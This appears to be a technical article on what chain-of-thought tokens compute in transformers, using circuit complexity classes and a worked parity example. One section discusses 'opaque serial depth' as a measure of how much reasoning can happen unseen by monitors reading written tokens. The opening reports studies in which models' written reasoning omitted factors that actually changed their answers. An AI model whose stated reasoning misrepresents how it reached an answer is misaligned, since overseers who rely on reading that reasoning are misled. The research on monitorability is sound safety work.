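# What chain-of-thought reasoning computes in language models

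## How a language model reasons in tokens, and what a formal account must explain

A language model is a neural network that takes text and predicts what comes next. Given a hard question, most current models first write intermediate text, sometimes pages of it, and then give the answer. Researchers call this intermediate text a chain of thought, and on many problems a model answers better with it than without it.

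*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models carry out multi-step reasoning, cites an analysis of 20 benchmarks in which prompting for a chain of thought helped a great deal in mathematics and symbolic logic, but helped far less elsewhere and sometimes hurt performance. The written reasoning is also a poor guide to what produced the answer. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) collects experiments in which the written reasoning left out factors that had changed the answer, and others in which models learned to give correct answers after irrelevant text. A formal account therefore has to explain why extra tokens help with some problems and not others, and how they can help even when they would mislead a reader who took them as an explanation.

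Nye and colleagues introduced the name "scratchpad" for this kind of working in 2021, and Wei and colleagues introduced "chain of thought" in 2022, when they prompted models to write out their steps. At first, users had to ask for the steps by showing worked examples or adding an instruction to think step by step. Developers then began to train models to write them whatever the prompt, and OpenAI's models of 2024 and DeepSeek's of 2025 made this standard. The main method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at a problem and training makes the tokens of the successful attempts more likely. Levy and colleagues point out that when the reward depends only on the final answer, the only constraint on the intermediate tokens is that they should help to produce that answer.

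### One forward pass

A token is a chunk of text from a fixed vocabulary, such as a word, part of a word, a digit, or a punctuation mark. Nearly all current language models use a network called a transformer, which first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a code for the token's position. The vectors then go through a series of layers, each of which replaces every vector with an updated one.

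A layer has two parts, attention and a small feed-forward network. Attention moves information between positions. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how the layer computes a query, a key and a value from each position's vector. To update one position, the layer multiplies that position's query with the key of each position it may read, which gives one score per key. It turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, each proportional to the exponential of its score, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. In a model that generates text, a position may read only itself and the positions before it. The feed-forward network then works on each position separately.

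After the last layer, the network uses the vector at the final position to predict the next token. One run from the input tokens to that prediction is a forward pass. A longer question gives the network more positions to process, but every position goes through the same number of layers. A 30-layer network, for example, uses 30 layers whether the input is "2 + 2" or a page of algebra. This limits the serial depth of a pass, which is the length of the longest chain of operations where each needs the result of the previous one.

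### Appending the token and running again

To write more than one token, the model appends the predicted token to its input and runs again. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, define this loop in two lines. Let f be the function that takes a string of tokens and returns the next token, and let the dot mean "followed by". Then

f^0(x) = x

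f^(k+1)(x) = f^k(x) · f(f^k(x))

After zero steps, the text is just the question x. Each decoding step runs one forward pass of the network on all the text so far and adds the resulting token to the end. The superscript counts these decoding steps. A reasoning step in the everyday sense, such as a line of algebra, usually takes many of them. For yes-or-no problems, Merrill and Sabharwal count an input as accepted when the model produces a special "accept" symbol after the allowed number of decoding steps.

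The definition treats f as a function with one output for each input, but deployed models usually draw the next token at random from a probability distribution. Levy and colleagues therefore count the random seed as part of the input, which is enough for studying what information passes from one step to the next.

That information is all in the tokens. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and in each interval they can read the board and add one word. They have to write anything they want to keep on the board, in ordinary words or in a private code. Real systems also cache the keys and values of earlier positions. This saves time but adds no information, because the network would compute the same numbers again from the same tokens.

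The cache does not remove the limit on serial depth either. A result computed in layer 5 at one position can feed layer 6 and above at later positions, but not layer 5 or below. Only a written token can carry a result from the last layer back to the first. Each token carries little information, at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000, but writing tokens makes long computations possible. If the 30-layer network writes 100 tokens before it answers, its longest chain of dependent layers grows from 30 to about 3,000.

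### The parity of 1011

Parity is a small problem that makes all of this easy to follow. The task is to determine whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s (answer 1) or an even number (answer 0). The string 1011 has three 1s, so its parity is 1.

A model can work this out in tokens by writing the parity of the bits so far. Start from 0 and change the value whenever the next bit is a 1:

| Bits covered | Previous parity | New bit | Written token |
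|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1011 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The chain of thought is 1, 1, 0, 1, and its last token is the answer. At each decoding step, the network has to find the last token it wrote and the next unread bit of the question, then combine them. The work per step is the same however long the string is.

The procedure is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input one symbol at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal define it in the usual way, with an input alphabet Σ, a finite set of states Q, a starting state q_0, a transition function δ and a set F of final states. The automaton reads symbols σ_1 to σ_n, moves by the rule q_i = δ(q_(i−1), σ_i), and accepts if the last state is in F. For parity, Q has two states, "even" and "odd", and "odd" is the only final state. The machine starts in "even" and switches state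 only when it reads a 1. On 1011 it goes through odd, odd, even, odd.

### State, update and subproblem

Researchers describe the role of such tokens in different ways. Levy and colleagues describe them as stored state, the information from earlier steps that the rest of the computation needs. On this view 1, 1, 0, 1 is a memory, and each token matters for the information later passes can extract from it. Merrill and Sabharwal emphasize that the model can use each token as "a kind of recurrent state", recomputed from the one before, which a transformer otherwise lacks. The process can also be described as decomposition, in which the model solves smaller problems, writes down their answers and reuses them to solve the original problem. Here the smaller problems are the parities of 1, 10 and 101.

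All three descriptions fit parity equally well. The third token, 0, is the state after three bits, the result of updating the previous state, 1, with the third bit, 1, and the answer to the subproblem 101. The descriptions refer to what a token holds, how it was produced, and which question it answers, so one token can fit all three.

Subproblems and a running state are still worth distinguishing, because they don't always occur together. Levy and colleagues use the Catalan numbers, a counting sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number after the first is a sum of products of earlier ones, and the sum uses all of them: 42 is 1·14 + 1·5 + 2·2 + 5·1 + 14·1. A model that writes out the sequence is solving subproblems, but each step needs the whole list so far, so the latest token alone is not a sufficient state. Parity can also be computed by splitting the input into halves. The halves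 10 and 11 have parities 1 and 0, which combine to give 1. Each half can be computed independently, so this version has subproblems but no single running state, and it is shallower than the chain.

The same paper uses the Catalan example to show that the written tokens determine little about the computation behind them. A function that adds 10 to everything it writes and subtracts 10 from everything it reads would produce 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and work just as well. Another could compute two numbers in each call and write only the second. The parity chain could vary in the same ways. For the string 1011, a network that handled two bits per pass would write 1, 1, and one that used 0 for "odd" would write 0, 0, 1, 0 before translating the last symbol into an answer. These examples show that a chain can lead to the right answer even if its tokens don't mean what they appear to mean, or if it leaves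 out some steps. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained models do anything like this.

### Circuits, depth and the complexity classes

Parity has both a chain-like solution and a shallow one, but other problems seem to have only a chain-like solution. Theorists use the classes of circuit complexity to identify these problems. A circuit is a network of simple gates, wired without loops from the input bits to one output. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. Depth therefore measures how long the computation takes when gates run in parallel wherever possible. Each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so a problem with inputs of every length needs a family of circuits, one for each length n. The classes limit how size and depth may grow with n. They suit transformers well, as Kolaitis and Sengupta explain, because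 a transformer also performs many operations in parallel through a fixed number of layers.

| Class | What it allows | Example problem |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant depth, polynomial size; AND, OR and NOT gates, with any number of inputs to an AND or OR | Do two 1s stand next to each other in the string? |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates, which output 1 when more than half their inputs are 1 | Parity |
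| NC1 | Gates with at most two inputs, polynomial size, depth proportional to log n | After a long series of shuffles of five objects, where does each object end up? |
| L (logarithmic space) | An ordinary computer with working memory proportional to log n, enough for a few counters and pointers | In a network where every point has one outgoing arrow, do the arrows lead from point A to point B? |
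| P | An ordinary computer with a number of steps polynomial in n | Is a set of facts, "if A and B, then C" rules and prohibitions free of contradiction? |

Parity is in TC0 because majority gates can count the ones in a string. With some constant inputs added, a majority gate can test whether a string has at least k ones, for any k. For 1011, the tests succeed up to k = 3 and fail at k = 4, so the count is exactly 3, and a last layer of gates checks whether the count is odd. The depth is the same for every string length. Pan and colleagues mistakenly list parity among the problems that a constant-depth transformer cannot solve. Under realistic assumptions about numerical precision, the known limit on transformers that answer directly is TC0, which includes parity.

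A finite automaton can also solve the shuffles of five objects, with one state for each of the 120 possible arrangements, but this problem is complete for NC1. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026), a paper on neural circuits, credits this result to Barrington in 1989. Complete means that every problem in NC1 can be converted into this one in a very simple way, so a TC0 solution to the shuffles would put all of NC1 inside TC0. Counting is enough for parity because the order of the bits makes no difference, but the order of shuffles matters, and five is the smallest number of objects for which the known shallow methods fail.

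Each class in the table contains the one above it, but mathematicians have proved only the first of these steps to be a real increase in power. Parity is in TC0 but not in AC0. The proof that it is not in AC0 starts by fixing most of the input bits at random. This reduces a shallow circuit of moderate size to something simple, because a single 0 settles an AND gate and a single 1 settles an OR gate. But parity still depends on every remaining bit, however many are fixed. Furst, Saxe and Sipser introduced this argument, and Ajtai reached the result independently in 1983. Håstad later found essentially the best possible bound, which is that a circuit of depth d for the parity of n bits needs a number of gates exponential in n^(1/(d−1)). Wesonga (2026) has since checked the proof by computer in *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean*, along with a construction of parity formulas of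 logarithmic depth. Together these show that NC1 is not contained in AC0.

Nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than NC1, than L, or even than P, so nearly every theorem that a transformer cannot solve some problem without writing tokens is conditional. Merrill and Sabharwal's claim that such a transformer cannot simulate all finite automata assumes that TC0 and NC1 differ. A transformer can simulate them if it writes a number of tokens proportional to the length of the input. Their claim that a transformer without these tokens cannot find a route through a network of one-way links assumes that TC0 differs from NL, a class between L and P. Most complexity theorists believe these assumptions, but if TC0 turned out to equal P, none of these impossibility results would follow.

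AI systems have settled some famous problems in 2026, but not these. In November Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP question (whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve). In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow calls it the year's most important result in the field so far, but he finds no technique in it for separating the traditional complexity classes. He writes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that a proof that P differs from NP would have to show, among much else, that every possible set of neural network weights fails on a problem such as finding a large group of mutual friends.

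### What weights could do, what training finds, what happens on a run

These theorems usually consider every possible set of weights, and they concern a network's expressive power, which is the set of problems that some setting of its weights can solve. Learnability theorems address whether training finds such a setting with a feasible amount of data and time. Neither kind of theorem establishes what a particular trained model does when it answers a particular prompt.

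Parity shows how wide the gap between expressive power and learnability can be. In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) construct a small transformer that computes parity in one pass. Attention weights every relevant bit equally, which yields the fraction of 1s among them, such as 3/4 for 1011. The feed-forward part then works as a lookup table that maps each possible fraction to its parity. The table has to grow with the number of bits, so longer strings need a wider network, but suitable weights exist.

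Training rarely finds them. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) tested a harder version, in which only a secret subset of the bits counts, say the first, second and fourth of five, and the network has to discover which. The number of training examples that the transformers needed grew exponentially without intermediate steps, but only linearly when the training sequences included the partial sums. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that the same difficulty affects any differentiable model that learns from an averaged gradient, the usual signal for adjusting weights, and gets no help with the intermediate steps. The training method fails to find the secret subset even though the examples contain enough information to identify it. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, recovers the subset from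 a number of examples proportional to the number of bits.

Lintilhac and Shaikh add an upper bound on the error of an idealised learner. If the learner has a chain of thought, the bound grows linearly with the length of the string; otherwise it grows exponentially. This is weaker evidence, since a large upper bound does not prove that the error is large, but it supports the same conclusion. So for parity, written tokens make an enormous difference to what a network can learn, even though no known theorem shows that they are necessary. However, the training data in the 2024 experiments contained the correct partial sums. A model trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone has to come up with useful intermediate tokens by itself, and these results do not show how often it will.

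Theorems about expressive power can still guide experiments. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) uses several of them to predict that a task should be easy for transformers if it belongs to a given class and hard otherwise. An upper limit such as TC0 supports only the prediction that tasks outside the class are hard, because a problem can lie in TC0 and still be out of reach for a particular kind of transformer. Even that prediction may not hold for short inputs. The theorems concern inputs of unlimited length, and a fixed network may well solve every 20-bit case of a problem that no fixed network solves at all lengths.

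High scores are weak evidence of how a model reached its answers. Pan and colleagues describe a study of models doing arithmetic without writing any steps. The models had learned to treat the operations as if their order made no difference. They did well on problems that followed a fixed template, but their performance collapsed when the researchers shuffled the premises. Written steps do not remove the ambiguity. A model that prints the running parities 1, 1, 0, 1 for the string 1011 may have computed each token from the one before, or it may have counted the 1s in the question and printed the rest because its training examples looked like that. Both methods produce the same text, including the correct answer. Researchers can distinguish them by changing the third written token from 0 to 1 and letting the model continue. If the model is updating a stored parity, it will now end on 0, and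 if it is counting the 1s in the question, it will still end on 1.

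## What a model can compute before it writes a token

A forward pass does a great deal of arithmetic, but mostly in parallel, with each layer processing every position at the same time. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that if a transformer has a fixed number of layers and about log n bits of numerical precision, where n is the number of input tokens, then one forward pass can solve only problems in TC0, the class of constant-depth circuits with majority gates. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that this limit comes from parallelism itself. Transformers are practical to train at scale because few of their computations have to wait for others, and any architecture with the same advantage would probably have a similar limit.

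### From layers to circuits

The proof replaces each part of the network with a small circuit and checks that the depth doesn't depend on n. This depends mainly on the precision assumption, which limits each vector to c·log n bits, where c is a constant and logarithms are base 2. Ten bits can number every position in a text of 1,024 tokens, so a vector can point to a few other positions, but it has far too few bits to hold the whole text. It also has only 2^(c·log n) = n^c possible values. That number is polynomial in n, so a circuit of polynomial size can contain a complete lookup table for any function of those bits. NOT gates supply the negated bits, one AND gate detects each possible value, and one OR gate per output bit combines the AND gates for the values that make that bit 1. The circuit has depth 3 however complicated the function is. A lookup table for a function of the whole input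 would be too large, because n free bits require 2^n rows.

Let h_j be the vector at position j, and let s(h_i, h_j) be the raw weight that position i gives to position j. An attention head computes

a_i = Σ_j (s(h_i, h_j) / Z_i) · h_j, where Z_i = Σ_j s(h_i, h_j)

The circuit for one layer has five stages:

| Stage | Depth |
|---|---|
| Raw weight for every pair of positions, in parallel | 3 |
| Sum of the raw weights, Z_i | d⊕ |
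| Each raw weight divided by Z_i and multiplied by h_j | 3 |
| Sum of these products | d⊕ |
| Feed-forward network and everything else that works on one position | 3 |

Here d⊕ is the depth of a circuit that adds n numbers of log n bits each, with rounding like that of ordinary computer arithmetic. Majority gates can do this in constant depth, and the two sums are the only stages that need them. The token and position codes at the bottom of the network add 3 more, so a transformer with d layers becomes a circuit of depth

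3 + (9 + 2d⊕)·d

For 30 layers that is 273 + 60d⊕, whether the input has ten tokens or ten million. Only the number of gates grows.

So far, the circuits for different input lengths could be unrelated. Such families can decide questions that no algorithm can, which makes them an unrealistic basis for comparison. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore prove a stronger version, in which a machine with memory proportional to log n can write out the circuit for each input length n. This makes it meaningful to compare transformers with ordinary complexity classes such as L and P.

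The theorem covers the choice of a single token. Each further token stacks another such circuit on top of the ones before it.

### How attention and precision change the class

Theorists have repeated this kind of simulation under different assumptions, and the answer depends on two of them. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the main results:

| Attention | Precision | One forward pass stays inside |
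|---|---|---|
| Hard: reads only the single highest-scoring position | Any | AC0 |
| Softmax (the usual kind), or an even average over the highest-scoring positions | A constant number of bits | AC0 |
| The same | About log n bits | TC0 |

Hard attention selects a single position, which AND, OR and NOT gates are enough to imitate. Softmax attention can average over the whole text, which lets it count if its numbers are precise enough. An even average over n positions gives each one a weight of 1/n, and with a constant number of bits this weight rounds to zero once n is large enough.

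Deployed models store numbers in a fixed 16 or 32 bits, so the AC0 bound would apply to them if texts could be unlimited in length. But at 128,000 tokens, log n is only about 17, so the assumption of logarithmic precision describes them better. Experiments also support this assumption. The majority problem, deciding whether at least half the bits in a string are 1s, is not in AC0. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, small transformers learned to solve it from strings of 8 to 32 bits, and the best of them still succeeded at 256 bits.

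All of these are upper bounds. The TC0 bound is essentially exact if the vectors can get wider as the text gets longer. Theorists conjecture that a model with vectors of fixed width cannot solve some problems in TC0.

### What the bound excludes

A problem is out of reach if it is complete for a class larger than TC0, so each exclusion depends on one of the unproved separations between classes:

| Problem | Conjecture needed |
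|---|---|
| Track a long series of shuffles of five objects | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Decide whether a path joins two points in a network of two-way links | TC0 ≠ L |
| Decide whether a given context-free grammar can produce a given string | TC0 ≠ P |
| Decide whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula | TC0 ≠ NP |

At least one limit on what a transformer can compute in one pass holds whether or not P equals NP. The permanent of a square matrix is a sum over every way of choosing one entry from each row with no two in the same column, where each choice contributes the product of its entries. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that Allender proved in 1999 that the permanent lies outside a stricter version of TC0, in which the circuits must be especially easy to describe. Merrill and Sabharwal's own theorem used a looser version, but later proofs place transformers with logarithmic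 precision inside the strict one. So no such transformer can compute the permanents of matrices of every size in one pass.

Even this does not determine how much serial work a model of a particular size can do at a given length. Working that out requires a count with actual numbers.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) proposed such a count in March in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. All three work at Google DeepMind and are interested in safety. If long reasoning has to pass through written tokens, people can monitor it by reading them. Counting layers is too crude for this purpose because it is unclear what counts as a layer, and one attention layer involves more consecutive steps than one matrix multiplication.

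They instead break the network into elementary gates. A gate may combine two numbers by an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the maximum, or apply a reasonably smooth function to one number. The depth of a network with weights θ is then

Depth(f_θ) = the minimum, over all circuits that compute f_θ, of the longest path through the circuit

where the circuits may have only polynomially many gates in the number of weights. Without that restriction a huge lookup table would make every network look shallow. To get from depth to opaque serial depth, they mark some points in the computation as interpretable. In an ordinary language model these are the input tokens and the written tokens. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of any stretch of computation between marked points.

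The paper's worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons, and one output. Each neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and then replaces a negative result with zero, which takes 2 steps. Each neuron in the second hidden layer multiplies four values by weights in parallel (1 step), adds the products in pairs and then adds the two sums (2 steps), and replaces a negative result with zero (1 step), for a total of 4. The output neuron multiplies and adds in the same way but keeps negative results, so it takes 3 steps. The network's depth is therefore at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

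The same bookkeeping for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, gives these bounds, where T is the number of tokens:

| Model | Layers | Depth at most | At full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4370 + 8·log2 T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6036 + 10·log2 T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8482 + 16·log2 T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11322 + 20·log2 T | 11,662 |

In the 27B model, 52 of the 62 layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, so they cost the same at any length. The other ten attend to the whole text. Each of them has to add up T numbers twice, and adding T numbers in pairs takes log2 T steps, which accounts for the 20·log2 T. Doubling the length of the text therefore adds only 20 steps. (In TC0 even this growth disappears, because a majority gate takes any number of inputs at once, while these gates take at most two.)

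These figures are upper bounds. Finding the shallowest equivalent circuit is generally intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the depth of one circuit they constructed, and another might be much shallower. Their automatic calculator, which misses some shortcuts, gives 14,856 for the 27B model. Many of the 11,662 steps are rescalings and partial sums, so the figure should not be read as the number of useful reasoning steps the model carries out before each token. The bounds limit what the model can compute in one pass, but nobody can prove that a specific everyday problem needs more than 11,662 steps.

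They are more useful for comparing designs. Let L be the number of layers, D the width of the vectors and T the number of tokens. The last column shows the expressions without their unknown constants, for the dimensions of Gemma 3 27B and, where it applies, 1,000 continuous thoughts:

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows at most like | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that writes tokens | L·(log T + log D) | about 1,900 |
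| Recurrent network | (L + T)·log D | about 1.7 million |
| Transformer with K continuous thoughts | K·L·(log T + log D) | about 1.9 million |

In a recurrent network, each position waits for a result from the position before it, so the hidden computation can be as long as the text. The formula for recurrent networks overestimates this length for some designs, such as Mamba, which has an equivalent parallel form only moderately deeper than a transformer. Continuous thoughts are vectors that a network feeds back to itself in place of tokens. If nobody can read those vectors, the passes between question and answer form a single opaque computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that nobody can read them in their formula for continuous thoughts, though they consider the question unsettled.

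That last observation comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that published its own version of the measure in 2026. Its gates may compute any function of two 32-bit values, and a circuit may have at most 10^26 of them. It also has a firmer rule for what interrupts an opaque path: a token counts only if the model first learned its meaning by imitating human text or other human-readable material. For a standard transformer the depth is roughly

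layers × (4·log2 width + log2 T + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. For Gemma 3 1B this gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, and a detailed count gives 1,954. The earlier bound for the same model was 4,490, so the numbers depend heavily on what counts as one step, and only figures from the same version are comparable.

Redwood Research finds no open-source chain-of-thought model with a depth above 17,000. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is one of the deepest, but about 12,200 of its depth comes from normalisation routines. Each of its 61 layers runs two of these routines, which take about 100 steps each. Each routine handles just 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so no reasoning could take place there. Redwood Research calls counting these steps a flaw in its definition of depth.

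Depth has also grown slowly. Among open models, it rises with roughly the fourth root of the number of active parameters. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Developers have lengthened serial computation mainly by having models write more tokens.

### Why parity is hard although it is shallow

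Parity is in TC0, so lack of depth can't explain why transformers have trouble with it. In one experiment in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, a four-layer transformer trained on 65,536 examples of eight-bit strings, only 256 of which can be distinct. It saw each string about 2,000 times, but in five attempts it got only 50 to 59% of its training examples right, where guessing gives 50%. It failed to memorise the 256 answers even though it had far more than 256 weights. The results on secret subsets of bits don't explain this failure, because every bit counts here and there is no subset to discover.

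Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the difficulty to the number of bits that can change the answer. The sensitivity of a function f at a string x is the number of positions where flipping the bit changes f(x). The average sensitivity takes the mean over all strings of length n:

as_n(f) = (1/2^n) · Σ_x (number of positions i where flipping bit i changes f(x))

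Flipping any bit of an input changes its parity. For example, 1011 has odd parity, and its four neighbours, 0011, 1111, 1001 and 1010, all have even parity, so the sensitivity at 1011 is 4. For n bits, parity has an average sensitivity, as_n, of n. A function that returns the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1 at any length. The average sensitivity of majority grows roughly as the square root of n, because a single flip changes the result only when the vote is close. For 101 bits, it is about 8, compared with 101 for parity.

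The argument starts with how flipping one input bit affects the network's internal values. Attention can concentrate on a few positions, which is why functions of a few bits are easy, but it can't concentrate on every position at once. When it spreads its weight over n positions, flipping one bit changes the result by only about 1/n. For parity, that small change has to reverse the output, so the network must amplify it.

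One way is to use large weights. The other is layer normalisation, a standard component that divides a vector by the spread of its own entries. If the entries are nearly equal, the spread is close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies small differences enormously. Hahn and Rofin prove that the network needs at least one of the two:

C · E[B²] ≥ as_n(f) / √(n·log n) − H/n

C depends on the size of the weights, B is the combined magnification from all the normalisation steps, E is the average over inputs, and H is the number of attention heads. As the strings get longer, the right-hand side grows without limit for parity but not for majority, which needs no large magnification on average.

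Such magnification is fragile. It depends on entries cancelling almost exactly, and a slight change to the weights spoils the cancellation. To measure this, Hahn and Rofin shift all the weights θ by a small random amount Δ of size ρ and record how far the outputs T(x) move:

sharpness = the average over x and Δ of (T_(θ+Δ)(x) − T_θ(x))²

With the two answers coded as 1 and −1, the paper proves that however small ρ is, the sharpness for long enough strings is at least as_n/n, minus a term that is tiny for wide networks. For parity, as_n/n is 1, which is the error of a network that always outputs 0, halfway between the answers.

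Training adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce error. For parity, the error is low only in a very small region around the weights that compute it, and the error outside that region gives little indication of where it is. This also explains why a network that has learned parity on short strings tends to fail on longer ones, since it will make mistakes at some length unless its weights are exactly right.

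Hahn and Rofin then trained transformers on inputs of fixed length, from 4 to 30 bits, and kept the runs that succeeded, so parity is learnable at these lengths with the right settings. Sharpness rose steadily with length in the parity networks, but it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose in the networks trained on majority or the first bit. In runs on 25 bits, sharpness jumped when the error fell to zero.

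A model can avoid this problem by writing out the running parity. Each new token then depends on only two bits, so the sensitivity of each step stays constant as the input gets longer. When Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer this way, its sharpness was still low at lengths of around 300.

The theorem describes the loss landscape, not the path training takes through it, so the claim that training misses such narrow solutions is still an inference. Hahn and Rofin also proved the theorem for transformers in which every position can attend to every other, while positions in language models can't attend to later ones. But the inference fits a wider pattern. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that addition and multiplication are both in TC0, yet transformers learn addition much better. Addition has low sensitivity,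 while multiplication has high sensitivity. Finding the median of a list is also in TC0 and has high sensitivity.

The TC0 bound therefore can't be the whole reason that reasoning tokens help. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* provides further evidence by comparing the TC0 predictions with what small transformers learned on 19 kinds of task. The predictions were right for 10 of them, and the other nine were all tasks in TC0 that the transformers failed to learn. The transformers also failed on the two tasks thought to lie outside TC0, both about finding paths in graphs, but those graphs had only eight points, and a theorem about unlimited lengths doesn't apply at that size.

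Sensitivity is not a complete explanation either. Predictions based on it were right for six of nine tasks. One wrong prediction was for the parity of two or three bits at positions named in the question, which has low sensitivity but which the networks never learned. Another was for binary addition at longer lengths, where more training data still improved the results. The networks also failed to learn to check whether a particular link appears in a list when training labeled only the final answer. They learned this task at nearly every length when the question came first and every link had its own label, so suitable weights existed, but the original setup gave too little training signal to find them.

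### Which tasks gain from reasoning tokens

If chain-of-thought tokens help by adding serial depth and by splitting sensitive functions into insensitive steps, the gains should be largest on serial, symbolic problems. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague and colleagues, 2024), the analysis of 20 benchmarks that Pan and colleagues cite, fits this prediction. But it tested models that were prompted to write out steps, and most leading models now learn to do this in training.

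*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* includes a cleaner comparison on a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025. The researchers gave it the same prompts with reasoning off and at medium effort, on inputs of 8 to 128 items. With reasoning off, neither GPT-5 nor any of four other models could handle parity, path-finding or repeated look-ups at 128 items. With reasoning on, GPT-5 solved nearly all the tasks at every size. The exceptions were binary addition, where it sometimes ran out of tokens; bracket matching, where the unusual answer format was probably the cause; and one look-up task that combined three positions.

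Reasoning helped on the tasks where theory predicts a gain, but also on some where it doesn't. With reasoning off, the models also failed at majority and at reporting the symbol at a given position in a list of 128. Neither task needs much depth or has high sensitivity, and small transformers trained for the purpose learned to do both in a single pass. The researchers suggest that large models differ because of how they split text into tokens and what they train on. A general-purpose model may never have learned a one-pass method for finding the 97th symbol in a list. If it can write out the symbols with their numbers, it only needs to add one to the last number and copy the next symbol at each step.

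## How written tokens store and update a state

To write each token of the running parity, a network has to recover the previous parity, find the next unread bit and combine the two. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that, for any finite automaton, a transformer with fixed weights can make the corresponding state updates on inputs of any length. They specify what each attention head and feed-forward layer computes, so a reader can follow the state from one token to the next.

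### Running a finite automaton

The input begins with a start marker at position 0, and its n symbols occupy positions 1 to n. After the last symbol, the network writes the automaton's starting state. It then writes one state per token until the final verdict.

The old state is the token the network has just written, so it is already in the vector at the current position and the network doesn't need to look it up.

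To look up the next symbol, the network has to know how many symbols it has used. One attention head gives equal weight to the start marker and to every state token before the current one. The head reads the value 1 at the marker and 0 at the state tokens, so its output is 1/m, where m is the number of positions it attends to. When the starting state is the current token, m is 1, and it grows by one with each further token, so m is always the number of the symbol to fetch. A head in a later layer then retrieves the symbol at input position m.

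The feed-forward network applies the transition rule, which is a finite table. Parity has two states and two symbols, so four neurons are enough, one for each pair. Each neuron can add an indicator for its state to an indicator for its symbol, subtract 1, and replace a negative result with zero. It is then active only when both are present, and the output weights map the active neuron to the name of the new state.

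For 1011 the string fills positions 1 to 4. At position 4 the network writes "even", which becomes the token at position 5:

| Position | Old state | m | Symbol fetched | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | even | 1 | 1 | odd |
| 6 | odd | 2 | 0 | odd |
| 7 | odd | 3 | 1 | even |
| 8 | even | 4 | 1 | odd |
| 9 | odd | 5 | none left | accept |

The network writes six tokens for four bits: the starting state, one state per bit, and the verdict. (Merrill and Sabharwal give the cost as n + 1 steps because they count only the passes that read a written token.)

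To continue, the network needs a state with two parts: the automaton's state, which the last token holds, and the place in the input, which only the number of written tokens records. After three bits, the network has written even, odd, odd, even. If someone deletes one "odd", the last token is still correct, but m falls from 4 to 3, so the network fetches the third bit a second time and ends on "even", the wrong answer.

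### The layer-norm hash

An attention score is the product of a query and a key, so a large key can score higher than a key that equals the query. To fetch the second bit of 1011, the network uses the query 1/2, and the four input positions have the keys 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Position 1 gets the highest score, so the network would fetch a 1 instead of the second bit, which is 0, and compute the wrong parity.

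Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with a device they call the layer-norm hash. It turns two numbers into four and divides them by their joint length:

φ(x, y) = (x, y, −x, −y) / √(2x² + 2y²)

Layer normalisation already does this. It normally subtracts the mean first, but these four entries have a mean of zero, so only the division has any effect. For a query number q and a key number k, the score becomes

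φ(q, 1) · φ(k, 1) = (qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1))

This is the cosine of the angle between the arrows (q, 1) and (k, 1). Setting it equal to 1 and squaring both sides leaves (q − k)² = 0, so the score reaches 1 only when q and k are equal. For the second bit of 1011:

| Input position | Bit | Plain product | Hash score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.949 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.250 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.990 |
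| 4 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.976 |

An attention head that reads only the highest-scoring position now gets the right bit. The state tokens have all-zero keys, so they never score highest.

However, Merrill and Sabharwal show that a neighbouring position's score can come within about 1/(2i⁴) of a perfect match at position i, a difference of about 5 × 10⁻¹³ at position 1,000. In 32-bit arithmetic, the neighbour's score would round to 1 from around position 65 onwards, and the lookup would blend two symbols. Telling neighbours apart takes roughly 4·log2 n bits, or about 70 bits for a text of 128,000 tokens. The theorem allows this much precision because its limit of c·log n bits leaves the constant c open, but a deployed model could not use this exact lookup on a long text. It might find the symbol another way, such as by using its position codes, which the proof does not need.

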